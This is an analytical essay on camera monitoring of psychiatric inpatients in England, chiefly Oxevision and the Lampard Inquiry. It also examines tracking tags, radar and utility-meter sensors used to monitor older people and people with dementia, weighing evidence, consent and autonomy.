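*Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room* gives patients the clearest description of the system. It is a leaflet from Oxford Health, one of the public NHS trusts that run hospitals in England. A unit in the bedroom contains an infrared camera and two infrared lamps. The lamps give off a red glow that patients may notice, but the glow does not mean that anyone is looking. The camera runs continuously while the system is on, but staff do not see a continuous picture.

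To check pulse and breathing, a nurse opens a clear view of the room that closes after 15 seconds. The software finds the pulse from "micro-blushes" of the skin, as BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* describes them. If that isn't long enough, the nurse has to go to the room.

The system also alerts staff when a patient has been in the bathroom or close to the bedroom door for a long time, when she leaves the room at night, or when someone else comes in. Staff who respond to an alert get a 15-second view too, but it is blurred. A management rule forbids them to open the view more than twice in a row.

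Oxford Health stores clear video on site for 24 hours. Authorised people may watch it only to investigate a serious safety concern when there is no alternative, and the trust promises to notify the patient if they do. It keeps other data only in blurred, anonymous form, and the camera records no sound.

Oxford Health tells patients that the camera system is not a constant video feed like CCTV, while campaigners object to filming around the clock. Both descriptions can be accurate because staff see short clips, but the camera keeps recording between them. If a patient undresses in front of the camera, a clear picture remains until the next day.

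The alerts in the leaflet depend on where a patient is and how long she has been there, and none of them detects self-harm directly. Most people who take a long time in the bathroom are in no danger, so staff are likely to get many false alarms, with the same risk of alarm fatigue as on other wards.

### What the cameras are meant to prevent

Staff on psychiatric wards watch patients closely with or without cameras. Oxford Health's staff must observe every inpatient at least once an hour, day and night, so someone who sleeps for eight hours gets about eight checks, any of which may wake her. A camera lets staff do the same check from outside the room.

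Better sleep is one of several promised benefits. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and care services in England, commissioned and published a rapid evidence review by the research firm SQW, *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025). Marketing and guidance materials for one system, which the review does not name, predicted fewer assaults, falls and incidents of self-harm. Trusts also hoped to use less restraint, save staff time and cut costs.

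The technology spread quickly. Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler (2022) reported in *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards*, national guidance approved by a forum of nurse directors, that about half of England's 54 mental health trusts used it. They knew of only one supplier. A public inquiry into deaths in Essex was also told that half of the trusts used it, according to *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, a Press Association report published by Hits Radio in October 2026.

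Odunlade and colleagues compared death rates to show why wards needed such technology. Unexpected or unintended events caused one death per 2,700 occupied bed days among mental health inpatients in 2019/20, against one per 26,000 in general hospitals. The mental health rate represents 2,469 deaths that year. But the same guidance reports 1,109 inpatient suicides across the whole UK between 2009 and 2019, or about 100 a year, so suicide can account for only about 4% of those deaths. The comparison makes psychiatric wards look dangerous, but it doesn't show how many deaths a bedroom camera might prevent.

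Suicide on a ward is also too rare for most studies to measure. Those figures imply roughly one suicide per 66,000 bed days, or about one every nine years on a full 20-bed ward. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 400 such wards in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. Researchers therefore count more frequent events, mainly self-harm and restraint, so the case for the cameras depends on how well those counts reflect patients' safety.

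### The outcome studies

SQW reviewed 68 documents and conducted 11 interviews. It found limited evidence that the cameras reduce self-harm, most of it from one study. On the wards with cameras, that study found a relative reduction of 44% in bedroom self-harm incidents and 48% in bedroom incidents involving ligatures.

These would be large benefits if the cameras caused them. The summary gives only percentages, so the 44% drop could be a fall from nine incidents to five. If the wards adopted cameras after a bad period, some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, as with the before-and-after studies of bed alarms.

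Both results also concern bedrooms, where the cameras are. A patient who knows her room has a camera may harm herself somewhere else, which would lower the bedroom count without making her safer. The CQC review cites examples of this kind of effect from some people with experience of the system, suggesting that the technology could increase or alter the risk of self-harm. These examples cannot establish how often this happens. A count of all self-harm by the same patients, wherever it occurred, would help.

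The evidence on restraint has a similar weakness. One trust reported 26% less restraint in four psychiatric intensive care units, which treat the most acutely unwell patients. Staff elsewhere thought the cameras could reduce restrictive practices. But some of SQW's interviewees and some of the literature described the camera itself as a restrictive practice, in which case a ward that restrains fewer people but films all of them may not be less restrictive overall.

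Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Odunlade and colleagues cite 18 peer-reviewed articles and six reports on the technology and its benefits. They also cite two reports from NHS users of the system, at least one of which the company compiled. The company's UK managing director sat on the working group that wrote the guidance, although the group excluded company representatives from some sensitive discussions. A company has an obvious reason to collect reports from satisfied customers, though none of this proves the results wrong.

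At NHS England's request, the mental health policy unit of the National Institute for Health and Care Research carried out a systematic review. The unit concluded that current evidence does not support using surveillance technologies on psychiatric wards to improve safety or care quality or to reduce costs. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* quotes this conclusion. The review does not rule out that better studies would find a benefit.

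Stop Oxevision links to a paper on the statistical problems of a more recent meta-analysis. The paper's main criticism, given in its title, is that the meta-analysis found no statistically significant association between Oxevision and four of five measures of patient safety. That undercuts any claim that the cameras make patients safer in general. If the system had no effect on five independent measures, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one came out significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95⁵). A single favourable result among five is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from a study that chose one measure in advance.

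However, campaigners would be wrong to treat the other four results as proof that the cameras do nothing. As with the bed alarm trials, a non-significant result can still be consistent with a useful benefit.

### What patients and nurses report

The favourable surveys come mainly from trusts that use the system. According to Odunlade and colleagues' summary of the company's compilation, patients reported feeling safer, sleeping with less disturbance and having more privacy. Hourly bedroom visits by a nurse also intrude on privacy, which may explain the last finding. Staff reported fewer incidents, less serious harm, better care and a better experience at work.

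Other patients and nurses fear that video monitoring could damage their relationships with each other, compromise privacy and dignity, create mistrust and replace human care. Sears (2026) reports these findings in *Patients Warn That Mental Health Surveillance Could Undermine Care*, published by Mad in America, a website that often criticizes psychiatry. NSUN also cites independent research with patients, carers and staff in which surveillance undermined trust and safety.

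People can differ sharply about the same camera, so these results contradict each other less than they seem to. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Camden and Islington NHS Foundation Trust began testing a camera on a 12-bed acute ward for women. Some patients were positive about it and a few were strongly opposed. A trust that relied on an average satisfaction score could overlook those few and impose a camera they find frightening because most other patients don't mind it.

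Praise from patients on the ward also warrants caution, because many of them cannot leave and they depend on the people asking the questions. Patients who join a campaign after discharge are not a representative sample either, but they can speak more freely.

### Installed by default

Camden and Islington's trial led to a formal complaint. *The Guardian* covered it in December 2021, and the nurse directors' forum then began work on its guidance. In a statement to the forum, the trust accepted that the patients' concerns were valid. The pandemic had disrupted staffing, so nurses had not explained the system consistently. The trust had also paid too little attention to privacy in what it called "the only private space they have in a restrictive environment".

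Its staff had also disagreed about consent. One view was that a camera is just another way to carry out the observations every inpatient must have, and that patients therefore can't refuse one any more than they can refuse a nurse looking in.

This argument is weakened by the fact that the camera does more than the nurse. A nurse looks for a few seconds and leaves no recording, while the camera runs between checks and stores clear footage for a day. Because a nurse can do the check in person, a patient who refuses the camera is only asking for a different method of observation.

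Odunlade and colleagues advised against installing cameras in only some of a ward's rooms, because staff would have to follow different procedures for different patients. That could be dangerous if, for example, a nurse saw nothing worrying on the monitor and forgot that one patient had no working camera. But wards already manage such differences, since some patients need hourly checks and others need a nurse with them all the time. A trust can also install the equipment in every room and leave it off until the patient agrees to its use.

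Some patients' illness makes them fear being filmed. If a woman believes that strangers are filming her, staff cannot honestly tell her that nobody is while a camera is on in her bedroom. Sophie Alderman, who was 27, took her own life at Rochford Hospital in Essex in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, has said that Sophie's illness made her deeply uncomfortable with cameras and afraid of being spied on. According to Smith, there was no clear record that Sophie understood the system or consented to it, or that anyone had considered how it would affect her. Smith told the Essex inquiry that the monitoring contributed to her daughter's paranoia.

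This evidence comes from a mother, and the inquiry has not yet published its findings. Other evidence also points to problems with consent at the same trust, Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) describes a 2025 review of how the trust obtained consent, which gave only "limited assurance". In March 2026, after a complaint from a patient known as Miss B, the health service ombudsman required the trust to pay her compensation for failings in its use of Oxevision and to change its policy.

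The trust then considered whether to pause the system or keep it with immediate controls. It kept the system, but the camera stays off unless the patient gives informed consent. This means a patient who is too ill or frightened to object on her first night is not put on camera by default, as she would be under an opt-out system. Staff have to carry out her checks in person until she is well enough to decide.

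### A choice between the camera and a nurse

Oxford Health's leaflet, last reviewed in April 2025, describes a similar choice. Staff will ask patients whether they want the sensor on, or off with only in-person checks. Patients can change their minds at any time, and the trust promises that this will not affect their care.

Letting patients choose between a camera and hourly visits is useful even though nobody knows how well the cameras work. Suppose a patient has a 0.2% chance each night of seriously harming herself in her bedroom, which would do her 100 units of harm. If a camera prevents 44% of such incidents, it spares her an expected 0.088 units a night (0.2% × 44% × 100). If hourly visits wake her and do her 0.5 units of harm a night, she is better off with the camera even if it prevents no self-harm. Another patient might sleep through the visits but lie awake afraid of the camera.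 If that does her 1 unit of harm a night, she is worse off with the camera even if it does prevent 44% of incidents.

The result changes for a patient in much greater danger. If her risk were 5% a night, the camera would spare her 2.2 units of harm, more than the fear causes. But a patient at that level of risk usually needs someone with her, and a camera that staff check for 15 seconds at a time is a poor substitute.

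The choice may be less free than it looks. The same leaflet describes the sensor as an important part of patients' care, which some will take as a hint that they should agree. A patient who wants to go home may also agree in order to seem cooperative. If staff on a short-staffed ward do in-person checks clumsily, with lights and noise, a patient may accept the camera only to get some sleep. A trust could look for such pressure by recording how many patients decline and checking whether some wards have almost no refusals.

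Newer devices might make the choice easier. According to the CQC's guide for inspectors, some companies are developing radar systems that show staff a dot or stick figure instead of a picture. This would avoid images of people in their bedrooms but still track where a patient is and for how long, so someone who fears being watched might find it no better.

### NHS England's principles and the CQC's guide

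In February 2025, NHS England published eight principles for the use of digital technology on psychiatric wards. They cover human rights, consent and individual decisions, equal access, patient involvement in design, therapeutic care, safety planning, evidence, and outcome measurement. Bedroom cameras are the most contested example of this technology.

The guidance on consent is fairly strict. Staff should always seek consent from a patient who has capacity, and trusts must never use a technology as a "blanket approach" for everyone on a ward. If a patient lacks capacity, staff should turn to someone with legal authority to decide for her, such as an attorney or a court-appointed deputy. If there is no such person, staff must make a best interests decision with her family, carers or advocate as appropriate. Once she regains capacity, they must ask for her consent. Her care plan must include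 the reason for using the technology, a review date and an explanation of how to withdraw consent, and she must get a copy.

Other principles address the worry that cameras replace people. Trusts should not use technology to make up for low staffing by reducing the time nurses need to spend with patients. If a product is supposed to free up staff time, trusts should check that it does and that staff spend that time with patients. This would give trusts a second measure alongside the number of incidents.

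NHS England also tells trusts to examine the evidence for the particular type of ward before they buy. If good evidence is scarce and they still want to proceed, they should run an independently evaluated trial before any full rollout. A trust that later wants to use the product in a different setting must repeat its assessments. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026), North East London NHS Foundation Trust decided to adopt Oxevision on its inpatient wards after a pilot that began in June 2021 in the seclusion suite of a men's intensive care unit. Staff use a seclusion suite to isolate patients during a crisis, and what works there may not suit an ordinary bedroom where someone lives for weeks.

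The CQC issued its guide for inspectors in August 2025, the same month as the evidence review. SQW had first reported its findings 17 months earlier. The guide, *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services*, tells inspectors to check that each patient has an individual care plan or risk assessment for the technology, that staff have training, and that the trust has safeguards against misuse. Providers must tell patients about the cameras, must not use them for covert surveillance, and should not aim to cut staff numbers with them.

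The CQC asks for less than NHS England does on consent. Its guide says that providers should follow the Mental Health Act's code of practice and consider patients' views when patients are detained under the Act. It refers to consent or a best interests assessment only in other cases. A trust that overrode a refusal from a detained patient with capacity might therefore satisfy an inspector by showing that it had considered her objection. Detained patients have the least power to refuse, and NHS England's principles do not distinguish between them and other patients.

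NSUN called the principles "vague and disappointing". It mainly objected that trusts have no obligation to follow them and face no consequences if they don't. It also objected that NHS England described breaches of the law as something patients might sue over, which leaves people who are ill and often detained to enforce their own rights. NSUN found no sign that NHS England had written the principles with patients, although the principles require trusts to involve patients at every stage.

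The last objection is only partly fair. NHS England says that two large engagement projects, one of them about bedroom monitoring, shaped the principles, and that it drew on care standards patients had helped write. It doesn't say who helped write the principles themselves. The complaint about enforcement is stronger. Trusts must follow human rights and data protection law whatever NHS England publishes, and the CQC can act under regulations on consent, dignity and safe care. But these duties already existed while half of the country's mental health trusts were adopting the cameras.

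Responsibility is also divided among three regulators. The CQC inspects the ward, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates the medical device inside the system, and the Information Commissioner's Office deals with the recordings. Stop Oxevision accuses these bodies of passing the problem to one another for years, and says NHS England referred ten trusts to the CQC only after the campaign had done its own review. The campaign's lawyers have asked the Information Commissioner to investigate whether the system handles patients' data lawfully.

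### The Lampard Inquiry

The Lampard Inquiry, which can legally compel evidence, has conducted the most detailed public examination of Oxevision. Its chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, is investigating the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023. Most of these deaths are unrelated to cameras, but Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that she has said the evidence on monitoring technology may have implications for all mental health units.

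In three weeks of hearings in July 2026, the inquiry heard about Oxevision from Essex staff and bereaved families. It also heard from a consultant mental health nurse and two biostatisticians whom it had appointed as experts. Four other trusts, including Oxford Health, gave written evidence on their own use of the system. A further hearing from 5 to 20 October covered resuscitation and monitoring, and whether the chair should make recommendations before her final report.

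Campaigners allege that some patients died because staff relied on the cameras instead of checking on them in person. The death of Elise Sebastian is central to this claim. She was 16 when staff found her unresponsive in her bedroom at a unit in Colchester in April 2021. She was supposed to have one-to-one care, but an inquest heard that the Oxevision alert for her room was muted and that she was alone for 28 minutes, according to Patient Safety Learning, which cites a BBC report. The inquiry has also heard testimony that staff on wards muted alerts or turned down the volume.

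If that evidence is right, two protections failed together, because nobody was with her and nobody could hear the alarm. The system would then have failed to do what its supporters promise, but it is less clear whether it also contributed to her being left alone. Staff may have felt able to leave her because they thought it would warn them, which would make the system itself dangerous. Or they may have left her for reasons that would have applied on a ward without cameras, in which case the system was useless on that occasion.

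The inquiry also heard that five patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years while Oxevision was monitoring them. These deaths show that the cameras do not guarantee safety. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*, which summarizes a *Guardian* report, points out that the figure does not establish that the system caused the deaths. Establishing that would require knowing how many patients the trust monitored and how many similar patients died without monitoring.

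Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety, defended the system at the inquiry in October 2025. She said it had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and had freed staff from paperwork. She cited 1,774 incidents in which patients could have come to serious harm if the system had not helped staff respond. This figure covers only occasions when the system worked as intended, so it leaves out alerts that nobody answered and visits that nobody made because a camera was there. It also does not show how many of these patients a nurse would have reached in time anyway.

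Cozens also conceded that the platform "may not be suitable for everyone". Asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she replied, "Possibly, yes". The next day the Essex trust accepted that misuse was possible on its own wards and at other trusts, according to NSUN.

The trust did not help its case when it submitted a statement describing "very substantial changes" to its use of Oxevision so late that lawyers had less than three working days to read it before an inquiry hearing. The title of BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* quotes the chair's reaction, and the trust apologized.

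Lawyers for several groups of families and for Stop Oxevision want the chair to act before her final report. In December 2025 they asked her to recommend that the Essex trust safely halt the use of Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. She replied that she would seek more evidence first, but would not hesitate to make an interim recommendation if she thought it necessary. On 20 October 2026 Peter Mant KC, who represents more than 70 bereaved families, asked for a suspension across England. Brenda Campbell KC, who represents other families, asked for an end to its use in bedrooms and wards.

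Turning the cameras off suddenly would carry some risk if wards had come to depend on them for night checks, because the wards would then need enough staff to visit every room. Removing the cameras in stages would give wards time to prepare. If the order of the wards were random, as in the Melbourne alarm trial, the staged removal would also provide some of the comparative evidence that trusts should have gathered before installing the system. Families who believe the cameras contributed to a death may reasonably object to keeping them on any ward for the sake of a study.

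The day after the October hearing closed, Stop Oxevision was still calling on the Lampard Inquiry's chair to recommend removing Oxevision in Essex and nationally. The chair has said she will make interim recommendations if she identifies issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients. Her final report is not due until mid-2028, according to BBC News' *Outcome of Lampard Inquiry delayed by six months*.

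## Location tracking and home sensors for older people

A nurse is usually nearby when a sensor on a psychiatric ward gives an alert, but most older people live at home, often alone, so their alerts go to a daughter at work, a call centre or a neighbourhood official. Families and care services use tags and home sensors mainly because they fear that a person with dementia will go out and get lost, or that someone will fall and lie undiscovered for hours. Supporters also argue that tracking gives people more freedom, since someone with a tracker may be able to take a walk that their family would otherwise forbid. Whether it does depends on how the family uses the information.

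### What the sensors detect

A GPS tag works out its position from satellite signals and sends it over the mobile phone network. A relative can see the wearer's location on a map, or draw a boundary and get an alert when the tag crosses it. Nursing homes use similar systems indoors. Berridge and Grigorovich (2022), in *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, describe alerts that are sent when a resident approaches a "virtual fence" or stays in one place longer than usual.

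A door sensor records each time a door opens. It can reassure a family that someone has come home, but it also logs the arrival of care workers, meal deliveries and friends. Radar units detect tiny body movements from reflected radio waves, without taking pictures, and software can work out breathing and heart rate from those movements. *老有所依｜毫米波雷达走进卧室，AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a Shanghai company that installs radar by the bed, in the bathroom and in the living room. The company's monitoring centre receives an alert if someone who normally gets up on time stays in bed.

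These devices are less accurate in use than in the laboratory. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) cites a study on a geriatric ward in which 32% of bed-exit alarms from a mattress sensor were false. Radar detected falls with few false alarms in laboratory tests, but in nursing homes more than half of its alarms were false.

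Even a correct alert helps only if somebody acts on it. 林 and 乐 describe a woman in Wuxi who left her bed at 1:10 one morning in February 2026. The radar company's operator responded to the alert within three seconds, saw that nobody was near the device and rang her three times without an answer. The operator called her family at 1:15. They went to her home and reported at 1:26 that she had slipped in the living room and had grazes. The operator called an ambulance at 1:29, nineteen minutes after the alert. A neighbour with a key might have saved ten minutes, while a faster sensor would have made almost no difference.

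The radar had detected only that she was out of bed. Most people who get up at night go to the toilet and come back, so a company that rang the family after every long absence would wake them with many false alarms for each actual fall.

### Guangzhou's water and electricity alerts

Guangzhou, a city in southern China, is trying a system that monitors older people's water and electricity use, so it needs no sensor in the bedroom. The civil affairs bureau runs it with the city's utility suppliers, starting with older people who live alone or have no family, in neighbourhoods that already have smart meters. Software models each household's normal use from past readings and gives an alert when water or electricity goes unused for a long time, or when use rises abnormally. Staff then telephone, arrange a visit if necessary and report what they found to the suppliers, who use the results to retrain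 the models.

林 and 乐 give the example of a 76-year-old who lived alone and whose water use was usually very regular. The system detected two hours of continuous water use. When staff telephoned, they learned that the resident was safe and staying with relatives. The family went to the flat and found a bathroom tap that had not been fully closed, so the alert did save some water.

Travel and hospital stays cause false alarms because the model has only meter readings. A flat uses no water whether its owner is visiting her sister or lying on the kitchen floor. Officials call the false alarms "false risks" and acknowledge that checking on them takes up neighbourhood workers' time. The bureau says retraining is gradually lowering the false-alarm rate, but it gives no figure.

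The rate of false alarms could easily be high. Suppose that 1,000 people are enrolled, that each is away three times a year for long enough to cause an alert, and that ten a year collapse at home and cannot reach a phone. Staff would then check 3,000 empty flats a year to find ten people in trouble, or 300 for each emergency. Retraining the system could prevent alerts when a woman makes her usual New Year visit to her son, but not when she is unexpectedly admitted to hospital. She could prevent most of these alerts by telling the office whenever she goes away, but she may dislike reporting her trips to an official more than getting the occasional phone call.

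The designers also have to choose how long the system waits before sending an alert. If a woman normally uses no water between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., a system that waits twelve hours would send an alert at 10 a.m. after a fall the previous night. One that waits ten hours would send it at 8 a.m., but would also send a false alert whenever she slept an hour late. Chen Xu, a sociologist at Wuhan University, told 林 and 乐 that this kind of monitoring is the least intrusive, but that help may come too late for a heart attack or a stroke.

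Enrolment is voluntary, and the bureau says some older people have worried about their data being collected. The worry is reasonable, because meter readings can show when someone gets up or spends a night away, as well as when they may have collapsed. The usual response to an alert is a phone call, which doesn't restrict anyone. But the alerts could do harm if officials or relatives began to treat each departure from routine as a sign that someone could no longer live alone.

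### Whether tracking gives people with dementia more freedom

Lahr and colleagues make the best case that sensors can support autonomy. They argue that sensors affect autonomy only through what carers do with the information, and that they support it most when they replace something more restrictive, such as physical restraint. Their discussion paper does not test this on any ward. They also report that existing research on sensors placed around a room mainly shows that the technology works, and does not evaluate it in people with dementia or measure patient outcomes.

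The argument depends on tracking actually replacing locked doors. Imagine two care homes that give location tags to residents with dementia. One unlocks its front door during the day and sends someone to look for a resident who has been out too long. The other keeps the door locked and uses the tags as a backup. Both may report that fewer residents go missing, but residents of the first home can now walk to the shops, while those in the second are only more closely supervised. A manager who counted only missing residents would think both homes had done equally well, or might prefer the second.

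A useful study would record how long residents spend outdoors, how often they go out alone and how often staff turn them back, as well as how many get lost or hurt. It would also record whether the home removed a lock or restraint when it introduced the tags. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether residents benefited from the tags or from the removal of the lock or restraint. Some residents might have managed without a lock, a restraint or a tag.

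Some evidence suggests that tracking can reduce older people's freedom. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) cites an ethnographic study of people with dementia and their carers in which sensors and fall detectors led carers to restrict movement, take away privileges and visit less often. An ethnography cannot show how common this response is, but it could arise when tracking reveals a risk the carer didn't know about. For example, a daughter who does not track her father may never learn that he crossed a main road on his way to the park. If he wears a tag, she can see on a map that he crossed the road, but not whether he enjoyed the park, and she may stop his walks even though his risk is the same as before.

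This weakens Lahr and colleagues' conclusion that avoiding harm is "not an issue" for sensors in clinical practice. They reason that the devices cause no direct injury and that staff presumably will not use the data harmfully, except to prevent something worse. But a carer who stops someone from walking usually believes she is preventing something worse. They take more account of this in their practical advice, which is that staff should use alarms to support what the patient is trying to do, not to force her back to bed.

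### Intensive automated care and the sense of autonomy

People may also feel less free even when nobody physically stops them. To study this, Huang surveyed 298 people aged 60 and over in the Chinese cities of Hangzhou and Ningbo for *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults’ Autonomy in Community Smart Care* (JMIR Aging, 2026). Participants had used or been exposed to services such as health monitoring and smart emergency call devices. They rated statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

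Some statements concerned how far care relied on automatic detection, reminders and judgments by the system. Others asked whether people still felt in charge of their care and daily routine. Huang proposed that the two might be linked by a feeling that the system was taking over people's decisions, or by a feeling of being watched. Some of the wording came from earlier interviews with 15 older people, including the complaint that "it feels like there are always eyes in the house".

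People who thought their care was more intensive reported less autonomy. Someone one standard deviation above average on intensity was about a third of a standard deviation below average on autonomy (a standardized coefficient of −0.36). Feeling watched and having decisions taken over accounted for about three quarters of the association, with feeling watched contributing slightly more (an indirect effect of −0.149, against −0.112).

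More intensive care was associated with a stronger sense that the system was taking over decisions, and this association was much stronger among people with low digital literacy (a slope of 0.56) than among those with high literacy (0.24). The association between more intensive care and feeling watched did not differ significantly between the two groups. Lessons in using the technology might help older people treat a recommendation as advice, but someone who understands a sensor perfectly could still dislike having it in the bedroom.

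The survey cannot establish that intensive care caused the loss of autonomy. Someone who already feels powerless may notice the system's interference more. Frailty may also explain why some people have both more devices and less control over their lives. Huang asked about health and chronic illness, but adjusted the main results only for age, gender and education. The statements also overlap, since a person who says the system makes her decisions has nearly said that she lacks autonomy. That could make the first pathway look stronger than it is.

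A separate experiment by Huang provides better evidence about cause because it randomly assigned older people to read about one of two imaginary care systems. It analysed 233 responses. The more intensive system monitored people continuously, issued alerts and shaped their care. The milder one mostly recorded and displayed information, and staff and the older person discussed what to do. Average reported autonomy was 3.66 for the intensive system and 4.06 for the milder one, a moderate difference (Cohen's d of −0.42). A randomly chosen reader of the milder description would report more autonomy than a randomly chosen reader of the intensive one about 62% of the time.

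The descriptions probably caused this difference, because participants were randomly assigned to them. But the descriptions differed in several ways at once, so people may have objected to the monitoring, the automatic decisions or the loss of a conversation with staff. Reading about a system is also different from living with one for a year. Neither study measured falls or rescues, so the results cannot show whether the protection was worth the loss.

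### What older people, families and staff want

In June 2020, Berridge and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults, 496 of them aged 65 or over, about technology that the person who mainly supported them might use. Most were at least somewhat comfortable with some monitoring. About 71% would accept location tracking while driving, and 58% would accept audio recording at home to detect changes in brain health. They also wanted control over it:

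| Option | Share who rated it very or extremely important |
|---|---|
| Pausing a device for privacy | 94% |
| Controlling when a mobile video-call robot turns on | 88% |
| Trying a device before deciding to keep it | 84% |
| Occasional reminders of what it collects | 76% |
| Being asked whether they have changed their mind | 67% |

Berridge and colleagues argue that comfort with monitoring depends on having such options, which most products lack. The ratings may not show how much respondents value each option, because they could call every one important without giving anything up. Asking them to choose between a cheaper device and a more expensive one with a pause button would show more about how much they value the button. The sample was also 96% white and unusually well educated.

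Younger respondents cared about control even more than older ones, which counts against the common assumption that future generations will not mind being monitored. Respondents who reported memory problems did not differ significantly from the rest, so these results give designers no basis for assuming that people stop caring about control when their memory starts to fail.

Berridge and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the adult children of people who received meals at home viewed passive monitoring more favourably than their parents did. The children greatly underestimated their parents' ability to understand it, and expected to involve them very little in the decision to use it. The disagreement is understandable because monitoring reassures the children, who don't have to live under it. Experience may matter too, since people in the 2020 survey who had had a parent with dementia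 were less likely to be among those who valued control most. This may be because they knew how hard it is to find enough help.

There is much less evidence on what staff want. Lahr and colleagues mention an unpublished survey of 11 nurses on a Swiss psychiatric ward for older people. All were open to using sensors, and they expected them to help most on night shifts. When asked what a sensor should report, they most often mentioned a fall or a frail patient about to get up. A night nurse responsible for a whole ward has good reason to want that information, but she still wouldn't know why the patient wanted to get up.

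### Who is told, and when

Berridge, Demiris and Kaye (2021), in *Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies*, asked 21 American and Canadian specialists how to reduce the harms of monitoring. The specialists answered two rounds of questions and saw a summary of the group's concerns in between. When they chose which technologies families should discuss with an older person first, 15 picked location tracking inside the home and 13 picked tracking outside it. Indoor tracking can leave an older person with no place where she is unobserved, even though it may seem milder than outdoor tracking.

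Letting people choose what a device senses is one way to give them control. A heat sensor or smart floor can detect a fall without a camera, and software can show a silhouette instead of a picture. The specialists also suggested letting people delete data and approve what others see, except in an emergency. A woman could then share that she is up and about each morning without revealing when she went to bed or with whom.

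Manufacturers have resisted pause buttons partly because a person with dementia might forget to turn the device back on. Berridge and colleagues propose a timer that automatically restarts the device and signals that it is restarting. An hour's pause each day would leave someone unmonitored for about 4% of the time, a small loss unless they always pause during a risky activity such as bathing. One specialist found that older people rarely used a pause button but felt calmer having one.

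The most useful proposal may be to have the system ask the person before it alerts anyone else. If a sensor detects that a woman may have fallen, the system could ask her through a speaker whether she is all right, and contact her daughter only if the woman asks for help or does not answer. Suppose 95 of 100 alerts are false, and she responds to 90 of those to say she is fine. Asking first would spare her family 90 needless calls, but would slightly delay the call in the five real emergencies. Early fall detectors did not let people cancel an alert, although false alerts were common.

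Asking the person first can be dangerous, because someone with dementia may say she is fine while lying on the floor, and a five-minute delay matters much more after a stroke than after a graze. The specialists therefore also recommended graded alerts, which show the estimated likelihood that something has gone wrong. A designer could combine the two, so that the system asks the person about a long bathroom visit but calls for help immediately when there are strong signs of a serious fall.

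### Consent when capacity declines

Lahr and colleagues point out that as dementia advances, people need more monitoring but become less able to consent to it. The specialists in Berridge, Demiris and Kaye's study recommended discussing the person's values early and writing advance directives that cover monitoring. For example, a woman might accept a tag for walks but refuse cameras, or let her son, but not her neighbour, see where she is.

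Such choices can become outdated. *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage* (Crowther and McGregor, 2022) notes that it is unclear how specific these directives need to be when the technology keeps changing. If someone agreed to a door sensor ten years ago, that is weak evidence that they would agree to radar that tracks their breathing. Preferences also change. In a one-year study cited by Berridge and colleagues, people without cognitive impairment grew less comfortable with video monitoring, while those with mild impairment remained as willing as before.

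When someone can no longer give valid consent, carers can still look for assent, meaning agreement shown in words or behaviour, and they also need to notice refusal. A man who keeps leaving his tag in a drawer may have forgotten it, or he may be refusing it. If his family sews the tag into his coat, they take away his simplest way of refusing. He has even less say over radar on the ceiling, because he can avoid it only by staying out of range.

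Crowther and McGregor argue that people must have an alternative without technology and be able to change their minds without losing care. They also argue that people who are legally considered to lack capacity should get support to take part in the decision instead of having someone else make it. This is a demanding standard. Consent to a tracking tag means little if the only alternative is a locked door, but a family that cannot afford a companion for daily walks may have nothing better to offer.

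Lahr and colleagues favour a lower threshold for using sensors in hospital. They recommend a bed-exit sensor for inpatients with advanced dementia who have a high risk of falling and cannot consent, because they think staff can assume it is in these patients' interests. They suggest making such sensors standard and argue that no significant harm is evident. But they also describe the evidence of benefit as sparse, and studies that do not record what happens to patients would miss most of the harm. The bed alarm trials, which did follow patients, give little reason to assume a benefit.

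Lahr and colleagues also call for regular review when a patient's health changes. A review could cover how many alerts were false, how staff responded to each, and whether the person now walks more or less. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans, 2026) likewise calls for safeguards that adapt as capacity changes, and suggests occasional check-in prompts instead of continuous monitoring. The legal scholar Deng Yong told 林 and 乐 that China's rules still do not settle who may exercise data rights for older people who have lost some or all of their ability to look after themselves.

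### When supervision becomes a deprivation of liberty

English judges have long recognized that protection can go too far. In 2007 Mr Justice Munby asked what good it was to make someone safer if it merely made them miserable. The law on deprivation of liberty is narrower and applies when the state is responsible for confining a person who has not validly consented. It may not cover a family that tracks a parent privately, but the state can become responsible once officials know that a private party is depriving someone of their liberty.

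From 2014, a person's contentment made no difference under the Cheshire West test of continuous supervision and control. Lady Hale, one of the judges in that case, wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage", and Crowther and McGregor took their title from this line. Tags and sensors could easily form part of such supervision because they showed staff where a resident was and helped them bring her back.

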